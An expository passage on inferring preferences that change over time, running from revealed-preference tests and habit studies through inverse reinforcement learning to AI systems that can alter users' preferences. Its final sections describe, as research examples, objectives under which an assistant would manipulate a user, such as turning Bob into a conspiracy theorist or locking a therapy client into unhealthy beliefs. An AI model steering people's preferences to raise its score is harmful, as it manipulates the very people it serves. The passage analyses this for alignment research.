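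Later experiments that dealt with the problem still found that choosing changes preferences. *Neural Correlates of Cognitive Dissonance and Choice-Induced Preference Change* (Izuma and colleagues, 2010) used the control condition with foods and found that choosing affected both people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) made sure that choices could not reveal existing preferences. Participants were shown only meaningless symbols, but believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed by too fast to see consciously. Once they learnt which destination they had "chosen", they rated it more highly than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not show this increase.

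*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), pooled more than 40 studies whose designs avoid the artefact. It found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the phenomenon holds up even though Chen and Risen were right about the method.

The change can also last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations before and after making hypothetical choices between them, and again two and a half to three years later. The effect of choosing persisted, but only for choices people had made themselves. Most of these experiments use options that people initially liked about equally, so a small change is enough to reverse a ranking. They give much less reason to think that choosing a seaside holiday would make someone who hates the seaside love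 it.

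## What choice data can show when preferences may have changed

In the experiments on choosing between posters, people's ratings could shift even if their preferences stayed the same. Economists have a similar problem with purchase records, because a change in what someone buys may not reflect a change in what they want.

### A test for fixed preferences

A woman spends £10 a week on tea and coffee at a café. Between the first week and the second, the two prices swap:

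| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 teas, 4 coffees | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 teas, 2 coffees | £10 | £8 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's drinks and had £2 left for more drinks. If she always prefers more drinks to fewer, her first choice implies that she ranks 2 teas and 4 coffees above 4 teas and 2 coffees, and her second choice implies the reverse. No fixed utility function fits both choices. The spare £2 matters because if both purchases had cost £10 at both sets of prices, she might have been indifferent between them.

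In longer records a contradiction can run through a chain, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out all such cycles. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies to machines such as radars, says that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rewards having more could have produced it. To check this, a computer looks for a utility level φ and a positive value of an extra pound, λ, for each week, such that for every pair of weeks s and k

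φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k × (cost of week s's purchase at week k's prices − cost of week k's purchase)

For the café, this requires φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

### Four explanations of the same purchases

The test shows that no fixed ranking of drinks fits, but it doesn't show why. Her taste may have changed. Suppose her utility is w ln(tea) + (1 − w) ln(coffee), so that she spends a share w of her budget on tea. If w was 0.2 in the first week and 0.8 in the second, she would buy exactly what the table shows.

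She may instead have a habit. Suppose her rule, which never changes, is to spend 20 percent of her budget on tea, plus 30 percentage points for each cup she drank the week before, up to some limit. If she drank no tea before the record began, she spends 20 percent on it in the first week and, after drinking two cups that week, 80 percent in the second.

New information could have the same effect. If she learnt after the first week that coffee was ruining her sleep, she might switch to tea while still wanting the same things, a pleasant drink and a good night's sleep. In that case only a derived preference, for coffee over tea, would have changed.

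Finally, the record may be wrong. If she really bought 2 teas and 6 coffees in the second week, which would also have cost £10, there is no contradiction. Or she may have been careless. Someone who doesn't mind wasting £2 in every £10 could make both recorded purchases with fixed tastes.

### Preference change without a violation

A record can also pass the test when preferences have changed a great deal. Suppose the prices stay as they were in the first week, the woman's budget doubles to £20, and w again rises from 0.2 to 0.8. She now buys 16 teas and 2 coffees. She couldn't have afforded this combination in the first week, so her choice then doesn't show how she would have ranked it, and some fixed utility function fits both weeks.

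Many real records of choices are a weak test of fixed tastes, because incomes grow or relative prices barely move. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, studied 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco between 1985 and 1997, each followed for up to eight quarters. Of these, 97.2 percent satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). But when Crawford simulated households that chose at random from what they could afford, 96.1 percent of them also satisfied it, so the high pass rate is almost no evidence that the real households had fixed tastes.

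### Why unrestricted change fits almost anything

If preferences can change in any way between periods, and the observer sees one choice per period, no record of choices can count against any theory of what happened, because each week the woman may have wanted whatever she bought.

One might hope to avoid this by letting only one taste change. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, studied a model in which utility in period t is

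v(q) + α_t q₁

Here v is a fixed function of everything the person buys, q₁ is the amount of one particular good, and α_t is the extra utility, positive or negative, that each unit of that good brings in period t. This model provably fits any finite record of prices and purchases in which the person buys a different amount of that good in every period.

The model is so flexible because a change in taste works like a change in price. A person with taste α_t buys what someone with the fixed tastes v would buy if the good's price were p − α_t/λ_t, where p is the shop price. Nobody observes this "virtual" price, so a modeller can set it to remove every contradiction. In the café example, the second week's purchase fits the first week's tastes if the woman acted as though tea cost less than £1, because the first week's drinks would then have cost more than the second week's. Tea cost £2, so a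 cup must have become worth over £1 more to her.

The same two purchases would fit if her taste for tea never changed and a cup of coffee became worth over £1 less to her. So even someone who knows that only one taste changed can't tell from this record which one. To learn more, economists have to assume limits on how preferences can change, and their conclusions depend on whether those assumptions are true.

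### Testing for habits

Crawford assumes that each household has a fixed utility function, which depends on its present purchases and on how much tobacco it bought in the previous quarter or two. Households are also assumed to look ahead, as smokers do in Becker and Murphy's model. Nobody can observe what smoking is worth to a household now or how it will affect the household later, so the test searches for any values of these two quantities that make the household's whole purchase record consistent with the model. Each household is tested separately, so the test doesn't assume that households have similar tastes.

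Random choices again provide a benchmark:

| Model | Households that pass | Random choices that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, each quarter's budget taken as given | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Fixed tastes, with planning across quarters | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
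| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Adding a one-quarter habit to the planning model raises the share of households it can explain from 4.6 to 24.4 percent, but the model can explain about the same share of random choices, so all of the improvement could come from its greater flexibility. The two-quarter habit does best relative to random choices and is the only real support for tobacco habits in the table. That support is modest, because the two-quarter model would also explain four in five random records.

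Failing a test doesn't show that tastes changed, either. The planning models assume that households correctly foresee prices and interest rates, and Crawford had only national figures for these. For half of the households that failed the one-quarter habit test, a difference of about half a percentage point between the interest rate they faced and the published average would be enough to explain the failure.

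Passing a test for habit formation also has more than one explanation. Some people may enjoy a holiday for months before it starts, so their present utility depends on future rather than past consumption. Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish this kind of anticipation from rational habit formation unless one assumes a particular form for the utility function. Crawford also warns that adding up purchases over a quarter smooths them, which can look like habit.

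Results vary with the goods and time span studied. In *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, Dynan (2000) used a model that links the strength of habits to how a household's consumption changes over time. She found no evidence of habits in American households' yearly food spending. Habits that fade within a few months could easily be missed in yearly data.

### The smallest change of taste that fits

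Some change in the taste for tobacco can explain almost any record of spending, so Adams and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would explain the data. They used British spending surveys from 1980 to 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by how heavily they smoked, and used data from every second year so that habits would matter less.

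Rising incomes would have hidden changes of taste, as they did for the woman with £20. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous purchases at the new prices. On that budget, a group with fixed tastes would never switch to purchases that would have cost less than its previous ones at the old prices.

In the study, price rises alone could not explain the behaviour of any group. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated had lost significantly more of their taste for tobacco than the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the two education groups did not differ significantly, and in several periods the behaviour of the less educated could be explained without any detectable change of taste.

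These estimates are lower bounds, so heavy smokers' tastes may have changed more. They also depend on the strong assumption that, within each education group, people kept the same rank from lightest to heaviest smoker. Adams and colleagues needed this assumption because the surveys interviewed different people each time.

The method's measure of taste may also include beliefs. By 1996, 83 percent of more educated people and 72 percent of less educated people believed that smoking caused heart disease. The paper's figures for 1984 are inconsistent with each other, but all are far lower. Someone who gave up cigarettes after learning this may have valued her health just as much before. Adams and colleagues suggest that information contributed to the change but did not formally test this.

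### Loyalty or lasting differences

People tend to buy the brand they bought last time. This may be state dependence, a causal effect of past choices on present ones, or it may only reflect lasting differences between people. The distinction matters to firms because, if state dependence is strong, a temporary discount can win customers who stay after the price goes back up.

Suppose half the households in a town buy brand A of margarine 90 percent of the time and the other half buy it 10 percent of the time, and all of them otherwise buy brand B. No purchase affects the next. Even so, a household that has just bought A buys it again 82 percent of the time on average, while one that has just bought B switches to A 18 percent of the time. The economist James Heckman called this pattern spurious state dependence.

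In a second town all households are alike, and buying A itself raises the chance of buying it next time from 18 to 82 percent. Two purchases per household aren't enough to tell the towns apart, but three are. After buying B and then A, households in the second town buy A 82 percent of the time. In the first town the figure is 50 percent, because a household that has just bought one of each is equally likely to belong to either group. But if the last two purchases affected the next one in the second town, its three-purchase figures could match the first town's too, so the researcher also has to assume a limit on how far back the effect reaches.

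In 2010, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi used data on margarine and orange juice purchases to test whether apparent brand loyalty reflected only lasting differences between households. They allowed for very flexible differences between households, then shuffled the order of each household's purchases. Shuffling keeps how often a household buys each brand but breaks any link from one purchase to the next. The apparent loyalty appeared in the true order and disappeared in the shuffled one, which suggests that lasting differences alone didn't explain it.

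The size of the effect is harder to estimate, partly because records begin after people have already been making choices. A household's first recorded purchase may reflect earlier loyalty. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common ways of handling this problem can bias the estimated effect by a factor of up to 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records.

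The ideal experiment would be to make a random group of customers switch brands and then check whether they switched back. Levine and Seiler came close to this in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* by studying bottled water purchases around hurricanes. People stock up before a storm, shops run out, and some households have to buy a brand they wouldn't normally choose. Immediately after the hurricane, these households returned to their earlier buying pattern, and Levine and Seiler found no significant evidence of state dependence. This is a more direct test than statistically adjusting for differences between households, but one emergency purchase of water may change preferences less than years of smoking or of buying a favourite margarine.

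### What further evidence can add

The four explanations of the café purchases make different predictions, so an experimenter could distinguish them. One test would be to take tea off the menu for a randomly chosen week and then restore the first week's prices. If the woman has a habit, she will go back to 2 teas and 4 coffees. If her taste has changed for good, she will buy 8 teas and 1 coffee. If the cause was what she learnt about sleep, she should return to coffee when the café offers one she knows won't keep her awake. If the second week's record was wrong, repeating that week's prices should produce 2 teas and 6 coffees.

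Evidence about beliefs helps because choices depend on both beliefs and preferences. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, which could reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game. Given that objective, researchers inferred players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their mistakes. Researchers studying shoppers are trying to find the objective, so they need to measure beliefs separately, for example with surveys. Many methods instead assume that people's beliefs are accurate. If beliefs change while the world stays the same, researchers using such a method can mistake learning for a change of preference.

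The degeneracy that Ng and Russell described arises even when the reward function is fixed. By Rawat and Rust's count, a decision problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while behaviour supplies only 20. Knowing the discount factor and beliefs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an observer is modelling how someone travels to work, with a discount factor of 0.9. The observer can add 9 to the reward for any action that leads to the office and subtract 10 from every reward received there. A loss of 10 next period counts as a loss of 9 now, so the changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same.

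The two reward functions can predict different choices in a new environment. If the road closes and the usual bus no longer goes to the office, the altered function still gives 9 for boarding it, but the later loss of 10 no longer occurs. The altered function may therefore predict that people will keep taking the bus even though they have no reason to.

Observing people in more than one environment can rule out such functions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, if an observer sees the same agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. They also describe field experiments in which economists fitted a model to a control group and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. These predictions are better evidence than a close fit to past choices, since a model flexible enough to fit anything will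 often predict badly.

The proof about two environments assumes that the agent has the same reward function in both. A commuter who moves from a city to a village faces different roads, but after a year there she may also have come to enjoy driving. If an observer allows her rewards to differ between the two places, the observer again has only her choices in each place to identify her reward function there.

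## Learning the objective of an agent that is still changing

An algorithm that learns the reward function of the commuter who moved to a village needs an assumption about how her rewards change over time. Under the standard assumption that they stay fixed, the learned function may not describe her at any time.

Suppose she takes the train on 90 of her first 100 working days in the village and drives on 90 of the next 100. Under the usual choice formula with σ = 1, the train was worth about 2.2 more than the car to her in the first period and 2.2 less in the second. She used each on 100 of the 200 days, so a learner that fits one fixed reward to all of them infers that she is indifferent, although she had a clear preference in both periods.

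More data can make this worse. Suppose her liking for driving starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 a day, and the learner averages all its observations equally. After 1,000 days her liking is 10, but the learner's estimate is about 5. Random errors have almost cancelled out by then, so the wrong estimate comes with a very small margin of error.

### How fast to forget

The usual remedy is to give recent evidence more weight. An exponential average does this with the update

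new estimate = old estimate + λ × (new observation − old estimate)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the true preference rises by v each period, every update closes a share λ of the gap between estimate and truth, and the drift then adds v. The gap stops changing when these are equal, so the estimate lags by v/λ.

A higher λ reduces the lag but lets in more noise. Each update keeps (1 − λ)² of the old error variance and adds λ² times the variance of one observation. The error variance therefore settles at λ/(2 − λ) times that of one observation. With v = 0.01 and observations that typically miss by 0.2, the results are:

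| λ | Lag | Noise variance, relative to one observation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1/19 | 0.0121 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1/9 | 0.0069 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1/3 | 0.0137 |

The best λ here is about 0.2, but it would be about 0.74 if the drift were ten times faster. To measure preferences well, an observer therefore needs a rough idea of how fast they move. Sudden changes call for a different λ again. After a jump, the estimate takes 22 observations to close 90 percent of the gap with λ = 0.1, and four with λ = 0.5.

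Exponential averaging also assumes that evidence only loses value with age. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey AI models that adapt through a stored history of actions and results while their parameters stay fixed. They note that old records may be stale or misleading after a change but may become useful again if the old conditions return. For example, someone may want ice cream every July and boots every January. With λ = 0.1 and one observation a day, everything the learner observed more than six months ago has a combined weight of less than a hundred-millionth, so it has to relearn the preference for boots every winter.

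### Limiting how rewards can change

A learner can restrict how the objective changes instead of discarding old evidence. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function may differ at every time step. They assume that the agent's choice probabilities follow the standard maximum-entropy formula and that the observer knows what each action does. Even under these assumptions, the reward is ambiguous at every step, so infinitely many sequences of reward functions fit the same behaviour.

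Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the sequence of reward functions with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record, finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, and then repeats this on the part that remains. They prove that no explanation has fewer switches and that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows. The agent may still have changed more often than this minimum.

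In tests on a 5×5 grid, with agents that moved for 50 steps and switched rewards five times, the algorithm found all five switches when given the exact choice probabilities. With estimated probabilities, it needed 8 million recorded runs to find all five. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. It never overestimated the number of switches. The method needs so many runs because it estimates behaviour separately at each time step, from runs in which the agent goes through the same changes at the same moments. Researchers can simulate such runs but can't record them from a person, who goes through her changes only once.

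Another restriction is that the reward always combines the same few features, with weights that vary. An agent might care about water and home, for example, and care more about water as it gets thirsty. Finding the smallest set of features is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues solve a standard approximation. They then used the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in new grids, where barriers blocked some moves or "sticky" cells tended to trap the agent. The scores are log-likelihoods, so closer to zero is better:

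| Rewards used for the prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few features, varying weights | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method, weights that wander randomly | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The few-feature method did best in both grids. But the fixed-reward model, which had the advantage of being given the true features, beat the earlier method in the grid with barriers. A model that allows for change may not predict better if the form of change it assumes fits poorly.

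### Following changes as they happen

These methods work on a complete record, whereas a monitor or an assistant needs an estimate while data are still arriving. Krishnamurthy analyses an agent that is still improving, taking small, noisy steps uphill on its reward. The observer infers the reward's slope from each step. The observer's algorithm then moves uphill over the same options with added random noise, so that it spends most time where the reward is high. The logarithm of how often it visits each option gives the reward, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. In one test with a fixed reward, 100,000 steps traced out the curved region of policies that scored well.

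The algorithm never reduces its step size, so it keeps reacting to change. Krishnamurthy proves three results for a reward that jumps at random among several functions. When jumps are rare relative to the step size, the reward is in effect fixed. When the two speeds are similar, the algorithm's target switches along with the reward. When jumps are much faster, the algorithm converges to an average of the reward functions, weighted by how much of the time each applies. A person who wants a sandwich before lunch and a book afterwards would then appear to want both moderately all day. The proof covers the limit of ever smaller steps, so it gives no margin of error for a particular record. The method also requires the observer to see the agent's learning steps, which is more realistic for a radar system than for a shopper.

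In *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, Cha (2025) considers organisations that repeatedly divide scarce resources, such as hospital beds, according to priorities that drift and occasionally jump. The theory assumes that each allocation is optimal under the current priorities and that the observer knows everything about the problem except the weights on those priorities. After each allocation, the algorithm measures how far its estimated weights are from making that allocation optimal and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch.

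Over T periods, the algorithm's total mismatch exceeds that of the best moving set of weights by at most a constant times

√T × (1 + V_T)

where V_T is the total distance those weights travel. If priorities eventually settle, V_T stays finite and the average excess per period shrinks to zero. But if they drift steadily, V_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average excess grows without limit. The guarantee is then empty. The algorithm also takes smaller steps as time passes, which suits an organisation that is settling down better than one that keeps changing.

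Cha compared three approaches on simulated allocations with drift, noise and a sudden shock. In a problem with several shared resources, the results were:

| Estimate of the priorities | Average error | Movement of the estimate, relative to true movement | Total loss from resulting decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 1.78 | 0 | 2,480 |
| A separate set each period | 1.30 | 57.9 | 1,917 |
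| Sets linked across periods | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1,215 |

Separate estimates were about as accurate as linked ones, but they moved 58 times as much as the true priorities. Reading them as a history would suggest constant changes of mind that never happened. In a simulated power network, linked estimates again led to the best decisions. But recovery from large shocks was slow, taking about 146 periods in the first problem and remaining incomplete after 200 in the power network.

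### Changing tastes or learning

All these methods attribute changes in behaviour to changes in reward. But someone new to a village who always wants the quickest journey may try the bus, the train and the car before settling on the train. If the bus later becomes the quickest, she will switch once she finds out. A model that assumes she has lost her taste for buses will wrongly predict that she stays on the train. An observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a real change of taste as learning. That observer will dismiss her earlier choices as errors and expect her present ones to last.

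Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from an agent that has a fixed reward but is still learning to act on it. They first assume only that the agent's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the best option by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last. The total loss from these guesses exceeds the agent's own by at most one round's worth.

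However, they prove that no method can reliably recover how much better the best option is. Suppose the train is worth 10 to a commuter and the bus is worth either 9 or 2. She may learn to take the train every day and behave identically in both cases. An assistant can then recommend the train, but can't estimate from her choices how much she would pay to avoid the bus.

An observer can learn more from an agent who never stops making random errors. If she prefers the train, how often she still takes the bus shows how close the two are in value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the whole reward function from such frequencies over time, provided the agent's own estimates converge to the truth and the observer knows how noisy the agent's choices are and the sum of the rewards.

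The way an agent's behaviour changes as it learns can also be evidence of its objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent follows a common reinforcement learning rule, which makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. An observer who knows the rule can work backwards from the change in behaviour to the reward. Since the observer can't see the agent's action probabilities, the method estimates one policy from each group of 15 consecutive runs and compares successive estimates. Larger groups reduce noise but mix behaviour from different stages of learning, which is the same trade-off as in choosing λ.

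In a 7×7 grid, a new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the observed agent. The first 750 of 5,000 runs were enough to infer the rough shape of the reward. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. With the test's discount factor of 0.999 and groups of 15, the error bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. Sivakumar and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the agent's learning rate, which nobody knows for a person.

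### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person discover what she likes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards, as with a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option each round, the robot picks that option or a different one, and the person experiences the result. The robot observes her suggestions but never the rewards.

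If the person already knows what she likes and only makes random mistakes, the robot can choose the option she suggests most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total loss is then finite, however long the interaction lasts.

The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose her usual desk arrangement is worth 0.5 a day, while a new one is worth 1 on 80 percent of days and 0 on the rest. She tries the new one, has a bad day, and from then on suggests the old one because its average so far is higher. A robot that picks her most frequent suggestion, and the latest one if there is a tie, will keep the old arrangement forever, losing an average of 0.3 a day. It treats her repeated suggestions as separate evidence, although they all rest on one bad day.

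The robot can fix this by trying every option now and then, at ever longer intervals, whatever she suggests. If her most frequent suggestion is the option with the best average so far, the share of rounds spent on worse options shrinks to zero. Chan and colleagues also computed good policies for the robot in a related game. When the person was still learning what she liked, the robot first explored on her behalf, then watched her choices and acted on them. When she already knew, it skipped the exploring.

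A person who learns poorly alone can be easier for a robot to help than someone who learns well. For example, someone choosing between two options that succeed 80 and 50 percent of the time might repeat an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. In the long run, she will pick the worse option in about 29 percent of rounds. But if she suggests an option each round and a robot makes the choice, the robot can infer from her next suggestion whether the last round succeeded. It can therefore learn as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

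All of this assumes that her tastes stay fixed and only her knowledge changes. It also ignores the possibility that the robot's choices alter her tastes. If her tastes drift, the early trials go out of date, and a robot that explores less and less may take a very long time to detect that an option she once rejected is now her favourite.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Every method here relies on a rule that links rewards to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think no simple rule can fully capture how people's preferences affect what they do. For the most common rules, they derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the rule before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate.

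This can happen when an observer assumes the wrong discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 prefers a lump sum of 20 now to steady payments of 3 per period. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 calculates that the steady payments are worth ten times a single payment, and so concludes from the agent's choice that each payment is worth at most 2 to the agent.

Now suppose the agent's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its rewards stay the same. It switches from the steady payments to the lump sum. A learner that allows only rewards to vary will infer that the agent now values the payments less. Changes in the agent's beliefs or skill can cause the same error.

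Skalse and Abate describe earlier work in which mistakes about the options open to a person had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. For example, an observer may conclude that a commuter dislikes trains when in fact she has never heard of the line. In other experiments, errors in the behaviour model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. Learning the behaviour model and the reward together from the same data is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation will always have useless explanations among its candidates, such as that the agent wants to do exactly what it does.

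### Acting while the goal may still move

An observer can correct a bad estimate later, but an assistant may already have acted on it in a way that can't be undone. Suppose a household assistant is 95 percent sure that a family would rather have more space than keep their piano. Each month, following the family's wishes is worth 1 and going against them is worth −1. The assistant can either sell the piano or put it in storage, where it can be retrieved at any time, for a monthly fee that reduces the value by 0.3.

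If the family's wishes never change, selling is worth 21.6 over two years (0.9 a month) and storage is worth 14.4. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that their wishes reverse, selling is worth only about 4.5, while storage is still worth 14.4, provided the assistant can read their current wishes as accurately as before. The assistant is equally sure of what the family wants today in both cases, so to choose well it also needs to forecast how long they will want it.

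Mayer's *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* studies small games where a robot helps a human and the goal can change position. When the human acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, although one might expect it to become more cautious. When the human acted optimally, the robot rarely took such actions. Real people are closer to the approximately optimal human, so the first result is more relevant, but games with two or four positions are weak evidence of what a household assistant would do.

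## Systems that can change the preferences they are meant to satisfy

The household assistant deciding what to do with the piano had to forecast how long the family would want more space, but it could also have influenced how long they wanted it. If it praised uncluttered living rooms every evening, the family might never miss the piano, and they would later judge that selling it was a good decision. A system whose actions affect what people want can score well by changing their preferences as well as by satisfying them.

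### Dynamic-reward decision processes

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's preference state θ to an ordinary one. The transition rule T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a) gives the probability that the system's action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s,a,s′). The state θ also covers beliefs and moods, because methods that learn rewards from human feedback rarely separate these from preferences.

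Each reward function scores every possible action, including actions the system takes when the person is in some other state. A sober person can say what her friends should do once she is drunk, and may disagree with what she will say then. Treating θ as part of the world state tends to hide this disagreement.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

R_θ(s₀,a₀,s₁) + R_θ(s₁,a₁,s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1},a_{H−1},s_H)

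where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Changing preferences don't always cause ambiguity. If a woman's taste in music changes but she always wants her flat at 20 degrees, her heating system has one best policy throughout.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show them, even if he stops believing them. No policy satisfies both preferences, so it is ambiguous what the system should do.

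### Measuring influence

People's preferences also change without AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … from what they would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

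The definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. Suppose a navigation app sends a cyclist along the river because that route is quickest, and she comes to love the river. If every optimal policy sends her that way, there is an influence incentive, even though the app's score would be the same if her tastes had not changed. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because unintended influence can also do harm.

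It is often unclear what would count as inaction. A news feed has to show something, so in one example they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar comparison with a reference policy, but use it to limit how far the system moves a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step. They note that the right reference policy depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

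### Scoring each step by current preferences

Perhaps the most natural objective is to satisfy people as they are at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

R_θ₀(s₀,a₀,s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁,a₁,s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he scores it at +100. Suppose he scores inaction at 10 per step in his natural state. The totals are then:

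| Horizon | Show conspiracy theories at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. His initial objection counts only once, because after the first step he no longer has it.

A larger penalty than −100 would not settle whether to influence Bob. He could object in proportion to how long the change would last by scoring the first step at −100 times the horizon, and influence would then never produce a net gain. But the Bob who believes in conspiracies could raise his own scores until it did, and the model gives no reason to stop at either point.

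Another reply is to accept the result, since Bob ends up highly satisfied. This assumes that one can add up satisfaction over time and compare it between his two states. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the same assumption leads a system to override a preference that never changes. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her altered state. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over ten steps, however, inaction totals 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping totals 185. The second total is higher because influence keeps her in a state where she scores both options higher.

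Influence of this kind is not always bad. A model with the same structure as Bob's could describe an AI fitness trainer that nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise, just as the young smoker's numbers could describe learning the violin. Diana dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. An objective that depends only on the model's numbers cannot treat Bob's case differently from Diana's.

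### Scoring everything by initial preferences

One way to avoid counting preferences that the system has produced is to count only those the person had at the start. The initial reward objective does this by using R_θ₀ at every step. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system shows him more until he believes them again. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily prevent this lock-in, because each time he would still want conspiracy theories.

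Something similar could happen with a therapy chatbot. If it learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game. The team scores 25 points for each dish, which requires three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. The person also gets up to one point of enjoyment from each delivery she makes, depending on how much she likes that task, and she comes to like whichever task she does. If she starts out liking only plates, a robot optimizing real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she learns to enjoy onions, because each dish offers more onion deliveries to enjoy. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when the delivery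 would help the team's score, because she might come to prefer onions.

A system that optimizes the initial reward objective can change the preferences that objective is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. To maximize reward under his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then score every step at −10. Replacing −10 with −1,000 would make no difference, because the objective ignores his later preferences.

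### Why long horizons encourage influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that the result in Bob's example does not depend on the specific numbers chosen. Their theorem covers processes with finitely many states, no randomness and two preference states, θ₀ and θ_Δ. The person starts in θ₀, moves to θ_Δ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, and can never move back.

Let r̄(π,s,θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, when the system follows policy π from world state s and preference state θ. Let s_Δ′ be the world state just after the switch. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

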